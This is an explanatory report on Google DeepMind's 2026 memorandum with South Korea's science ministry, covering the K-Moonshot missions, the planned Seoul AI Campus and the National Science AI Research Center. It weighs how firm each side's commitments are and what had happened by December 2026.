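# Google DeepMind's role in South Korea's K-Moonshot program and National Science AI Research Center

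## Who are the partners, and how did they come to work together?

On 27 April 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in scientific research. Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and head of the ministry, signed for Korea, and Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, signed for the company, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*. Such memorandums state an intention to cooperate and usually create no enforceable duty to deliver or pay. This one links DeepMind's research tools to K-Moonshot, the ministry's program to double research productivity by 2030 and complete twelve national missions with AI by 2035.

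### The science ministry and Google DeepMind

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) runs both research policy and digital policy, so one minister is responsible for AI in laboratories and for the AI industry. Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, after the impeachment and removal of Yoon Suk Yeol. In *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), JST, Japan's science and technology agency, identified AI, basic research and the training of researchers as the areas where Lee's science policy departs from Yoon's. The government raised the national research budget for 2026 to a little over 35 trillion won, which The Asia Business Daily described as the largest ever. Lee says he wants Korea to join the United States and China as one of the world's top three AI powers (Yi, 2026, *Google to open AI campus in Korea*).

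Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, as Gizmodo recounted. Koreans still associate DeepMind with a week in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo played Lee Se-dol, one of the world's strongest Go players, at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul and won four games to one. AlphaGo had learned the board game from records of human games and by playing against itself. Go, or *baduk*, has a large following in Korea, and the result made AI a subject of national discussion there almost immediately.

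DeepMind then applied the same kind of machine learning to science. Its best-known result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was already in wide use in Korean laboratories before the ministry reached its agreement with the company. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) reports that more than 85,000 researchers in Korea were already using it, though this is the company's own count and doesn't measure what they discovered.

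### From the AlphaGo anniversary to the memorandum

The ministry emphasized the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match. Bae and Hassabis signed in the hotel where Lee Se-dol had lost to AlphaGo, and Hassabis gave President Lee a Go board that he and Lee Se-dol had signed. The anniversary explains when and where the partners signed, but not why. The two sides had different reasons for working together.

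Two months earlier, the ministry had published its plans in a strategy paper, 과학기술정보통신부's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026). In it, the ministry first presented Google as a competitor, citing the company's 2023 weather model GraphCast and 2024's AlphaFold 3 as signs that the largest technology companies were entering scientific research with formidable technology and capital. The ministry also wanted companies to supply K-Moonshot with AI models, cloud services and computing power, and it would sign memoranda with those that wanted to join. Its list of companies to approach was mainly Korean and began with developers of the country's own large AI models. DeepMind could supply what the ministry wanted from companies, but it was also one of the firms whose advance had prompted the program.

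Google's interest went well beyond public science. Hassabis was in Korea from 27 to 29 April, his first visit in ten years. According to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026), he met the president and the ministry on the first day and the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG on the second. The third day included a closed meeting with 17 companies and a Google event for the Korean market. He called Korea's semiconductor industry and its robotics essential to the next stage of AI. The memorandum with the ministry was the only part of this broader commercial visit that concerned public research.

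DeepMind counts the Korean agreement among what it calls its National Partnerships for AI. It had already announced a partnership with the British government on materials science and clean energy in December 2025, promising to open an automated research laboratory in the United Kingdom in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). Singapore followed with its own memorandum on 20 May 2026, which its digital ministry announced in *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (MDDI, 2026). The Korean partnership, announced in April, looks more like the local version of an offer Google was making to several governments at once than a tribute to the city that hosted AlphaGo.

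After the signing, the two sides held a round table with four Korean specialists. Seok Chaok of Seoul National University and Kim Wooyeon of KAIST, a science university, attended as experts in biology and drug development. Park Haun of the company AIM Intelligence attended as an expert on AI safety. The fourth guest was Yoo Yong-kyun, head of a research center that had not yet opened. The way Korea organises public research helps explain why the ministry put that center in the middle of the partnership.

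### Korea's public research bodies

Much of Korea's public research takes place in 23 government-funded institutes outside the universities, each with its own field, such as nuclear energy, chemistry, machinery or materials. According to the ministry's strategy paper, the institutes together employ about 16,000 specialists and hold data from some sixty years of work. The National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST) oversees them.

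Two of the institutes are involved throughout K-Moonshot. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) works on computing, communications and AI, and the ministry wants it to build an AI model specialised in scientific material. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) manages scientific data and runs the national supercomputers. In spring 2026, outside researchers worked on a pilot version of the sixth supercomputer, Hangang, at an event KISTI (2026) held with the chip company Nvidia and others. The ministry's plan assigns ETRI and KISTI to build the first version of a Korean "AI scientist", a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, plans or runs experiments and interprets the results.

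KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a university and not one of the 23 institutes. It is the best known of four science and technology universities that the ministry relies on to train researchers in both AI and a scientific field. Google named KAIST, Seoul National University, and three ministry-supported centers for AI in biology among the first institutions it would explore working with.

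The government has used this system for national missions before. Its G7 Project, which ran from 1992 to 2001, aimed to bring Korea level with the world's seven leading countries in science and technology. Eight ministries took part, and the project spent about 3.6 trillion won, somewhat more than half of it from private companies. The ministry credits the project with a Korean high-speed train, the first commercial mobile network to use the CDMA standard, and the 256-megabit memory chip. The G7 Project aimed largely at products, which one institute and one company can often develop together. AI models need data from many laboratories at once, and the ministry says that research data in its own system are scarce and scattered, as are the people who could use them.

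The ministry intends the National Science AI Research Center (NAIS), which Google calls the National AI for Science Center, to pool data, computing and AI models for scientists across the institutes. It named the center as the focus of joint research and staff exchange with DeepMind. NAIS belongs to NST and was still organized as a *dan*, or group, at the end of July 2026, according to ZDNet Korea reporter 박's article *유용균 단장 "2035년되면 과학자가 곧 하나의 연구소"* (2026).

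### What "AI for science" means

The phrase covers the use of AI at any stage of research, from forming a hypothesis and designing an experiment to collecting and analysing data. The Korean ministry calls this a fifth paradigm of science. The numbering comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who in 2007 called research on very large data sets the fourth paradigm, after experiment, theory and computer simulation.

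A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. To find the shape by experiment, a laboratory has to purify the protein, often grow crystals from it, and then work out where its atoms lie from the way they scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and it sometimes fails. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, using patterns it learned from the many structures that laboratories had already measured. In Seoul, Hassabis spoke of 200 million proteins solved in this way. "Predicted" would be more exact, since a chemist who designs a drug around one of these shapes still has to test the drug. The predictions save time by helping the chemist choose which experiments to run.

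The ministry hopes for the same saving across the sciences. When it launched a new set of AI research projects in June 2026, it argued that researchers had relied too heavily on experience, intuition and trial and error, which took a great deal of time and money (정, *AI 모델 개발→과학기술 연구혁신 가속화 外*, 2026).

In late 2025, several governments began to treat AI for science as a matter of national competition. The United States was the first to act on a large scale. On 24 November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. It joins the department's 17 national laboratories with private companies. That December, Google and 23 other companies and non-profit organisations signed memoranda to take part, and in February 2026 the department published 26 scientific challenges for the program.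 The European Union and China had plans of their own, and Japan adopted an "AI for Science" strategy that concentrates investment on 17 fields, according to the Korean National Research Foundation's *Global Insight* (2026).

K-Moonshot closely resembles the American Genesis Mission, including its goal of doubling research productivity, and the ministry treated the American program as a model in its February paper. The ministry argued that no country had yet secured a lasting lead, so a middle-sized one could still catch up if it quickly gathered its scattered resources.

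The evidence for how large the benefits will be is weaker than the argument for speed. The ministry cited a McKinsey estimate that AI makes research and development at least 1.2 times as fast in fields such as drugs and semiconductors. It also cited a study in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The study does not show that AI caused the difference, because scientists who take up AI early may well have already been more productive, better funded or in faster-moving fields. It is reasonable to expect some gain from tools like AlphaFold, but a government can't learn much from either figure about how large a gain its spending will bring.

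### Who leads DeepMind now

Hassabis, who signed for Google DeepMind, no longer runs the laboratory. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as senior vice president. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

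Hassabis has kept closer ties to DeepMind than some Korean coverage suggests. According to the messages to staff that he and Pichai published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, his task is to advise DeepMind's new leadership and to work on the future of science and of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). He also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, as he did before August. In November, when Isomorphic had just raised 5 billion dollars, 유 (2026) described him in *허사비스의 AI 신약 기업 아이소모픽 랩스, 7조 원대 투자 유치…"인체 임상 정조준"* as staking everything on the company.

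The change affects Korea's personal ties to DeepMind more than its formal agreement. The ministry's partner is the organisation, and a memorandum does not lapse because a signatory changes jobs. But some of what Korea hoped for rested on Hassabis's word. Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said that Hassabis had agreed on the spot to a request for at least ten Google researchers, and Kavukcuoglu now directs the laboratory's staff. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Korea, or any other government partnership, in the August messages. DeepMind has also lost Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to its rival Anthropic.

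### Timeline, February to December 2026

- 25 February: The science ministry issues its K-Moonshot strategy, with twelve candidate missions.
- 27 April: Hassabis meets President Lee, then signs the memorandum with Bae. The president's office announces that Google will set up an AI campus in Seoul, as Reuters reported in *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (2026).
- May: The month in which, according to both the ministry and Google, the National Science AI Research Center was due to open.
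- 4 June: The ministry holds the opening meeting for its new research projects that combine AI with science and technology.
- 28 July: Yoo Yong-kyun, as head of the center, tells a conference of Korean science journalists that every scientist will become a laboratory in his or her own right.
- 5 August: Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive at DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations.
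- 1 September: The ministry settles a five-year plan to put 200 trillion won into research on AI, semiconductors, advanced biology and other strategic technologies, as 송 reported in *'추격형 성장' 꼬리표 뗀다…대체불가 기술강국 승부수* (2026).
- 29 November: Kavukcuoglu, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, declares Google back among the leaders in AI, as 이 reported in *구글 딥마인드 수장 "AI 선두권 복귀"…AGI 개발 속도* (2026).
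- 5 December: Hassabis's profile on Google's website, Google's *Demis Hassabis*, still gives his titles as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

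## What does the agreement commit each side to do, and what has been done?

The memorandum has three parts: joint research that applies AI to science, the development of AI talent, and the responsible use of AI. Google did not reproduce the text in its announcement, and the Korean press summarised the ministry's account, so outsiders have to rely on these two descriptions. They largely agree on the subjects, but the commitments are usually firmer in the Korean version.

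Both descriptions give very few dates. Korean officials said that Google would open its AI Campus in Seoul before the end of 2026. Four web and news searches, in Korean and English, found no report that it had opened by 5 December.

### What the two sides said they would do

The Asia Business Daily, citing the ministry, reported that the two sides will work together on research in life sciences, weather and climate, and AI scientists. Joint research and staff exchanges will centre on the National Science AI Research Center. The two sides will also seek to cooperate on building and validating AI models, using scientific data, and supporting the ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs.

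For the same part of the agreement, Google DeepMind listed five of its products as examples of what Korean institutions might use. They are AlphaFold; AlphaGenome, which helps scientists see how mutations in human DNA affect how genes work; WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather; AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that designs and improves algorithms; and AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps researchers form and check hypotheses. Google's list of fields also includes energy, which the ministry's does not.

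Google's wording is more cautious when it describes more specific work. For AlphaFold and WeatherNext, Google wrote that it "will explore" uses in Korea. For AI co-scientist, it looked forward to "joint research exploration" and to advising on the ministry's own AI scientist project. For AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, it described what the tools do and promised nothing specific. Newspaper coverage dropped some of this caution. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea* that Google "intends" to use AlphaEvolve to improve the prospects for new drugs. Google had written only that it was seeing useful examples emerge in drug discovery.

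The talent part of the agreement consists of internships at Google DeepMind and, according to the ministry, the AI Campus, which Google is to set up to support the internships. Google lists the campus under research instead. Google also mentioned 50,000 scholarships for job seekers to take its AI Essentials course, but it had already provided them when the partners signed the memorandum.

Both sides said they would work on responsible AI with the Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state-backed body that studies and tests AI risks. The ministry also said talks would continue about a "global AI hub" in Korea to address problems facing humanity. Google did not mention this hub, and the Korean reports give no location, owner or budget for it. It is separate from the Global AI Innovation Hubs that Korean ministers approved three days after the signing. Those are seven existing Korean offices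 abroad, which the government plans to convert to help Korean AI companies enter foreign markets.

The Korean side made even fewer commitments that an outsider could check. The ministry mainly contributes institutions: the research center, the three hubs and the AISI. In the published accounts, it does not promise to pay Google, buy its services, hand over any particular data or favour DeepMind over other suppliers.

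### What a memorandum binds anyone to

A document titled "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be legally binding. Courts generally look at whether the wording shows that the parties meant to bind themselves and whether the promises are definite enough to enforce. Many memorandums include a clause saying that they create no legal obligations, sometimes with exceptions for side matters such as confidentiality. The April accounts do not show whether this one has such a clause.

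Even without one, most of what the two sides described would be hard to enforce. To find a breach, a court would need to know who owed what to whom, and by when. A promise to collaborate in life sciences doesn't specify any of this, and a party that promised to explore an idea can drop it after exploring it without breaking the promise. The campus is the most definite item, but its deadline comes from Korean officials' statements, and the signed text may not include a date. The memorandum is also not a treaty, because Google is a company and not a state.

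If Google put off the campus until 2027, the ministry would have reason to complain but probably no claim for damages. The same would be true for Google if the ministry decided to build its AI scientist entirely on Korean models.

The parties' incentive to keep their commitments is mostly reputational. They announced their plans on the day Hassabis met the president, and Google wants much else in Korea, including closer ties with Korean chip and robotics companies. Google therefore has a reason to deliver something visible, though this is probably a stronger incentive to open a building than to pursue years of joint research whose early results few people outside the field would notice.

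A memorandum can still help by giving staff on both sides a mandate to spend time on talks, and research partnerships often go through this stage before they can write a contract with a budget. But a Korean laboratory that wanted to plan its work around a DeepMind tool would need such a contract.

### How firm each promise is

In its announcement, Google said without qualification that it will set up the campus and collaborate with the AISI, but it said only that it would explore the joint research and the internships. The working group, the ten researchers, the global hub and the 2026 deadline for the campus appear only in statements by Korean officials. Google may well have agreed to all four and left them out of its short announcement.

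The table lists the firmest promises first. In the last column, "no report found" means searches found no later news, and "unknown" means the evidence does not settle the matter.

| Promise | Who made it, and how firmly | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Campus in Seoul | Google "will establish" it; Korean officials add "within the year" | No report found of an opening; the deadline is 31 December |
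| Work with the AISI on safety | Both sides "will" collaborate | Unknown |
| Joint research in life sciences, weather and climate | The ministry: the two sides "will" collaborate; Google: to explore | No project named at the signing; later choices unknown |
| Support for the ministry's AI scientist project | The ministry: the two sides "will" collaborate; Google "looks forward" to advising | Talks on adopting two tools in May; no report found of an outcome |
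| Internships at Google DeepMind | Both sides: to look for opportunities | Unknown |
| Staff exchange centred on the National Science AI Research Center | The ministry only | Unknown |
| Joint working group with quarterly meetings | The ministry only | Unknown |
| At least ten Google researchers in Seoul | The president's office only, in two conflicting versions | Unknown |
| Global AI hub in Korea | The ministry only: to keep discussing it | Unknown |

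The Korean promises also look firmer in some English translations than in others. *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'* (2026), an early English version of the ministry's account in the Asia Business Daily, says the two sides will "explore" practical cooperation under the program. The same newspaper's fuller version says they will "seek to establish" it. The Korean news agency Yonhap also used "explore", in a report that the Lao news agency KPL carried as *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026). Google used "explore" for most of the research too, so the safer reading is that in April the partners had agreed only on fields in which to look for projects.

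### The working group

A joint working group is responsible for finding projects. According to the ministry, it will meet online every quarter and in person once a year to discuss specific projects and how to carry them out. The reports do not name its members or chair, or specify whether it can approve projects itself or only recommend them to the ministry and the company.

Counting from 27 April, two quarterly meetings would have come due by the end of October 2026 and a third by late January 2027. The first yearly meeting is due by April 2027. Whether the group has met or chosen any projects is unknown. A lack of press coverage would be weak evidence that it hasn't met, because officials and company staff can hold a video call without announcing it. A chosen project would be harder to miss, because it would need a Korean institution to host it, researchers to work on it and, in most cases,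 public money.

The ministry had no projects to show in the agreement's first days. On 30 April, Bae cited the memorandum to a meeting of science ministers as an example of international cooperation but named no projects, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026), whose machine-translated headline gets his name wrong. He told the same meeting that it was time to show the public some results from the government's spending on AI. The review he announced covered how ministries themselves were adopting AI, not partnerships with companies.

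The clearest sign of follow-up came three weeks later, on 20 May, when ZDNet Korea reported in the headline of an exclusive story that the government was discussing adopting AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve. Adoption would go further than the April announcements, because the government would have to decide who will use the tools, for what, and on what terms. Three searches for later news found no report of the outcome. The talks may have led to an unpublicised trial, or they may have stalled.

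Meanwhile, science ministers adopted a roadmap for K-Moonshot in September. At a seminar in Seoul on 10 November, the ministry promised to standardise and open up research data and to build computing infrastructure (송, 2026, *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원*). Korean laboratories will need both whether they use Google's tools or Korean ones, so this progress is not evidence that joint work with DeepMind has begun.

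### The AI Campus

The campus attracted more attention than any other part of the agreement. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said that Hassabis had disclosed the plan in his meeting with President Lee, a few hours before the signing (as Yi reported). Kim then described the memorandum as an agreement "on the campus", in Reuters' words, whereas the ministry treated the campus as one item among many.

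According to the ministry, Google will completely remodel its existing campus for startups in Seoul's Gangnam district, a space of about 2,000 square metres. The company described an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices. Several headlines said Google was "building" a campus, which suggests more construction than it has planned. The existing campus is presumably at the address given in Google for Startups' *Hello Seoul*, level B2 of Autoway Tower, near Samseong station. The campus there is open to the public on weekdays and had more than 42,000 members in 2024. Remodelling is much quicker than putting up a building, which made a deadline eight months away plausible.

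The place of startups is also unclear. The ministry and Kim both counted them among the future users of the campus, but Google's announcement described a hub for "Korean academia and research institutions", without including startups. A founder may want a desk, some advice and an introduction to investors, whereas a research group needs computing time, secure handling of its data and colleagues who stay for months.

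Google has described what will happen at the campus only in general terms. Korean researchers are to work there with Google's AI experts and get access to its most advanced scientific models, along with "programs and events". Google said only that it was "exploring collaborations" with Seoul National University, KAIST and the three AI Bio Innovation Hubs, though some reports treated them as existing partners. It gave no project, lead researcher or starting date for any of them. It also did not explain what access would add for Korean scientists who already use AlphaFold without a campus.

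Korean officials called the campus the first of its kind in the world for Google, a claim that GDN Online carried in its version of the Reuters story and The Next Web put in its headline, *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026). It may be the first place Google has named an "AI Campus", but Google had opened a similar center in Berlin on 5 March 2026, seven weeks before the signing in Seoul. Staff of DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud meet people from science, business and politics there. At the opening, Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, announced a long-term research partnership with the Technical University of Munich and the research center Helmholtz Munich (Matias (2026), in *We’re opening the Google AI Center Berlin*). The Berlin center was thus open and had named research partners on the day it was announced, while Seoul had only a plan for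 a building and a list of institutions to talk to.

Google has made a more substantial commitment to Singapore, where it has announced a DeepMind research laboratory with its own research scientists and software engineers, who will work on Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. Google has promised no such permanent team for Seoul, so the hub there depends on the people who come to it, while the Singapore laboratory can produce research even if no local institution takes part.

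The lack of any report of an opening is fairly good evidence that the campus was still closed in early December. The president's office had announced the project and Korean newspapers had covered it closely, so an opening ceremony would very probably have made the news, though a quiet partial opening is possible. Google still had more than three weeks to meet the deadline, and no known evidence shows that it had given up.

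### The request for ten researchers

Korea asked Google to send at least ten engineers from its US headquarters to be based at the campus, but accounts of Hassabis's answer conflict. Kim said both that Hassabis had "agreed to actively consider" sending researchers and that he had "instantly accepted" the request for at least ten. The Next Web printed both versions without reconciling them, while GDN Online reported only that Hassabis would consider the request. By the next day, the Asia Business Daily was reporting that he had "responded positively".

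Both versions come from Kim, and there is no statement on record from Hassabis to confirm either. Hassabis may have welcomed the idea on the spot and left the decision for later, which would fit everything Kim said. In that case, Korea received a friendly answer from a chief executive but no commitment from the company. Google did not mention the request in its announcement. The ministry mentioned researcher exchange in its account of the memorandum but gave no number, so the figure of ten seems to come from the conversation with the president, not the document that Bae and Hassabis signed.

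It is also unclear who would come. Most reports refer to Google engineers or researchers, while the Asia Business Daily wrote of ten DeepMind employees. This matters for K-Moonshot because a biologist or weather modeller from DeepMind could join a research project, while an engineer from elsewhere in Google might be more useful for helping startups build on Google's software. The reports do not cover how long the visitors would stay, who would pay them, or whether they would work on research, training or support.

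A resident group of ten could still help if Google chose them well. They could teach Korean teams how to use a model, find out why it fails on the teams' data, and report problems to the developers. But they could not staff joint programs in three fields at once.

Changes at Google since April have probably made it harder for South Korea to get scientific staff from the company. In August, ZDNet Korea's 김미정 reported that Google had concentrated DeepMind researchers on Gemini and on AI coding, where it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, Google had also broken up the team behind the Nobel Prize and moved its members to Gemini, so the people best placed to help Korean biologists may be busy with other work. The change of leadership may have mattered less, because the same report says Koray Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind's research organisation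 before he formally took over from Hassabis. It is unknown whether Google has sent anyone to Seoul under the April request.

### The internships

The internships are a smaller part of the agreement, and reports of the same announcement also differ on them. Google wrote that it was "exploring internship opportunities for Korean students". In the English versions of the ministry's account, the two sides will "identify" or "develop" such opportunities. The Korean technology site DigitalToday reported that they will "provide" them, the only wording that amounts to a promise that any student will get a place.

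The ministry's stated aim is for talented Koreans to experience DeepMind's research environment. Neither side said in April how many internships there would be, how long they would last, what they would pay, or whether interns would join a research team abroad or work at the campus in Seoul. These details determine how much of that environment interns would see. A few months in a team that trains large models would teach a student things that are hard to learn at a university, and much more than a placement at a hub without a permanent research staff. It is unknown whether any Korean student has started an internship under the agreement.

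### Money, data and ownership

Neither Google's announcement nor the Korean reports give a sum of money. The Next Web compared the Seoul agreement with one in Australia, where Microsoft also signed a memorandum with the national government and made commitments on infrastructure and skills. Microsoft put its plans at 25 billion Australian dollars. In Korea, Google will presumably pay to remodel its own premises, but neither side has said who would pay for computing time, visiting researchers, or the use of any model that Google does not already offer for free.

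The terms for data are equally unsettled. The ministry listed the "utilization of scientific data" as an area of cooperation, which could cover quite different arrangements. Korean scientists might run DeepMind's models on their own data and keep everything in Korea. They might upload the data to Google's servers and get predictions back. Or Google might receive Korean data to train or test its models. Each arrangement needs its own rules on where the data may go and what Google may do with it, especially if it includes patients' genomes or medical records.

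Ownership of results would also need rules. If a team at KAIST used AI co-scientist to find a promising drug target, with advice from a Google engineer at the campus, the university, the company and perhaps the ministry could each have an interest in the patent. The team would also want to know whether it could publish before anyone filed for one. Research contracts normally settle such questions before the work starts. Neither side described any rules on ownership or publication in April, which is not unusual for a memorandum that names no projects.

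The published accounts also omit the length of the agreement. Yearly meetings suggest that both sides expected it to last for some time, but neither gave an end date or a notice period, or explained what would happen to a Korean project that relied on a DeepMind model if Google withdrew the model or changed its price.

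## What is K-Moonshot trying to achieve, and how is it run?

K-Moonshot aims to double research productivity by 2030 and complete twelve missions in eight fields by 2035. What Korea wants from DeepMind depends largely on these goals, because the April memorandum left the choice of joint projects until later. Under K-Moonshot's February strategy, the science ministry (과학기술정보통신부) will judge productivity by scientific papers, but most of the missions should end in a machine, a material or a medicine, so Korea could do well on one goal and badly on the other.

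### Doubling research productivity

The ministry's measure is Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers worldwide. That share was 4.1% in 2023. The target for 2030 is 8.2%, which the ministry expects would put Korea about fifth in the world.

To double in seven years, the share has to grow by about 10% a year. But the program's task force started work only in May 2026. If the share is still unchanged at the end of that year, Korea will have four years left and will need growth of about 19% a year.

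Korea's number of top-1% papers has to grow faster than its share, because the top 1% expands as the world publishes more. Suppose, for illustration, that the world published 3 million papers in 2023 and will publish 4 million in 2030. The top 1% would grow from 30,000 papers to 40,000, and Korea's part would have to grow from 1,230 to 3,280, or about 15% a year.

Probably none of this measures productivity. Productivity is output divided by the labour and money that went into it, and a share of cited papers doesn't account for either. If Korea employed twice as many equally good scientists and doubled its share, the ministry would meet its target even though no scientist had become more productive. If AI instead doubled what scientists everywhere can do, Korean researchers would be twice as productive, but Korea's share would stay at 4.1%.

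Papers published in 2030 will need a few years to collect citations, so a fair count will come after the deadline. The strategy does not specify how to count papers with authors in several countries, and the method chosen can change a country's share considerably. It also does not specify whether the ministry will compare papers only with others in the same field. If the ministry compares papers across fields, moving researchers into a fashionable field could raise South Korea's share without any improvement in their work.

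The measure does have some advantages. Outsiders can check it and use it to compare countries, and publishing many weak papers written with AI would do little to raise it. Japan uses a similar one. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2026* (2026) repeats the government's aim of rising from 13th to third in the world within ten years by number of papers in the most-cited 10%. But Japan treats this as an indicator of research strength, which is a better description. Korea's figure will reflect how prominent Korean science has become, and only very indirectly whether AI has made it more efficient.

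### The twelve missions

The ministry collected ideas for missions from public research bodies and a public call, which drew 1,786 proposals between 16 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. It assessed the candidates by their future markets, global competition, Korea's existing strengths and the scope for using AI. Science ministers settled the list on 11 March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*. The final list covers the same twelve subjects as the February draft.

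The targets below come from the February strategy. The roadmap that ministers adopted in September may have revised some of them.

| Field | Mission | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced biology | Develop drugs at least ten times as fast | AI technology that proposes, designs and optimises drugs | Ten new "blockbuster" drugs created with AI |
| Advanced biology | Commercialise brain implants | Help for spinal cord injury and speech loss; commercial treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's | Overcome blindness and disorders such as dementia and depression |
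| Future energy | Ships powered by small modular reactors (SMRs) | Basic design and tests of main equipment complete (by 2029) | Full design complete and construction under way |
| Future energy | A small Korean fusion plant | Design complete | Demonstrate electricity generation |
| Future energy | Affordable, very efficient solar modules | 30% efficiency in a 200 cm² cell | Power systems for buildings using 35% efficient, 800 cm² cells |
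| Physical AI | Humanoid robots | Korean humanoids in use for housework and care | Humanoids that live alongside people |
| Physical AI | General-purpose AI models and computing for robots | Core technology in Korean hands | Use across industry and daily life |
| Space | Data centers in orbit | Core technology tested in space | Launch and trial service |
| Materials | Security from rare-earth shortages | Technology to replace heavy rare earths completely | Technology to cut the use of light rare earths to a minimum (by 2033) |
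| AI scientist | A world-leading AI scientist | Researchers and AI jointly form hypotheses, run experiments and check results | Fully autonomous scientific discovery |
| Semiconductors | Very fast, low-power AI chips | Core technology for extremely small and vertically stacked chips | New chips for very large AI models and for use inside devices |
| Quantum | An error-corrected quantum computer | A quantum computer made entirely in Korea | More than 1,000 industrial problems solved with quantum computing and AI |

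Some of these targets are easier to check than others. An independent laboratory can measure a solar cell's efficiency, and it will be clear whether a fusion plant delivers electricity. "Humanoids that live alongside people" could describe almost any outcome, and so could the spread of physical AI, the ministry's term for AI that acts through robots and other machines. Whether the program solves 1,000 industrial problems will depend on what the ministry counts as solved.

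AI's role also varies widely. For fusion, the ministry wants to build a virtual reactor from the experimental data of KSTAR, Korea's existing fusion device, so that researchers can test designs and operating conditions on a computer. For the ships, it plans an AI simulator to shorten the development and testing of a molten salt reactor. Both are clear uses of AI to speed up research. But the plans for space data centers and semiconductors mostly describe hardware on which AI will run, and include no way for AI to help develop it. "Solving twelve missions with AI" is therefore a generous description of the list, since several missions are industrial projects that Korea would probably want anyway.

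### Who is in charge

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon heads the K-Moonshot Task Force. Under the February design, it has a group for each of the eight fields and a council of ministries, including those for health, industry and climate. Staff work is done by an office inside the science ministry, the research council NST and the National Research Foundation.

Each mission has a program director (PD) and a supporting institution, often a government-funded research institute. The ministry promised directors "strong authority". They are meant to adjust existing projects, plan new ones and follow the work from early research to a commercial product. At each milestone, they are meant to decide whether a project moves to its next stage, and they can rewrite its aims along the way.

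The regular meeting of science ministers then reviews progress on the missions. Bae chairs this meeting as well as heading the program. The ministry said it would publish the main achievements but did not promise to publish the reviews, so outsiders may find it hard to learn whether a mission has fallen behind.

The ministry had planned to name the directors in March, but NST and IITP, a state agency that manages information technology research funding, did not finish jointly selecting them until 21 May. Six days later, Bae appointed all twelve at a ceremony in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony*. Five are professors, four work at government-funded institutes, two run companies and one comes from IITP. For example, Nam Jinwoo of Hanyang University leads the drug mission, and a researcher from the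 Korea Institute of Fusion Energy leads the fusion mission. The directors are special research fellows, and some may serve only part-time, which leaves them little time to steer a national program through several ministries.

### The dispute over the directors

Critics soon questioned how much authority the directors had. On 15 June the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), a state-funded research institute, published a brief on how to make K-Moonshot succeed. STEPI had itself taken part in the program by running the expert panels that judged the public's ideas for missions. According to *Budget Authority for Program Directors Crucial for 'K-Moonshot' Success* (Park, 2026), the directors' powers remained ill-defined, and outside the major projects they could only advise on budget changes.

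STEPI wanted each director to control a budget for the mission, with power to stop, merge or expand projects, and it wanted a special law to guarantee this. The ministry had already proposed a K-Moonshot act in February. STEPI also proposed funding missions in phases, with more money only after early tests had succeeded, and working out in detail how each mission would use AI. Hong Seong-ju, a senior research fellow at STEPI, argued that success would depend less on "what to do" than on "how to break through" (quoted in translation in Koo, 2026, *STEPI outlines execution strategy for K-Moonshot project's success*).

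The ministry acted on part of this within weeks, though not necessarily in response to STEPI. A directive clarifying the directors' powers and duties took effect on 30 June. The headline of Edaily's *과기정통부, K-문샷 PD에 기획·조정 권한 준다* (2026) describes these as powers to plan and coordinate, which is less than the control over money that STEPI had asked for. A directive is also an internal rule of the ministry that issues it, so it can't oblige the health or industry ministry to put its own projects under a K-Moonshot director, which only a law could reliably do.

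By then Lee Minhyung, head of the company Astheromorph, had resigned as director of the AI scientist mission, soon after taking the post in May. His departure set off an argument about vetting and conflicts of interest, and the government considered changing how it selects directors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Moonshot Faces First Major Test*. Someone who runs an AI company knows the field well, but as director may influence projects that their company or its competitors could bid for.

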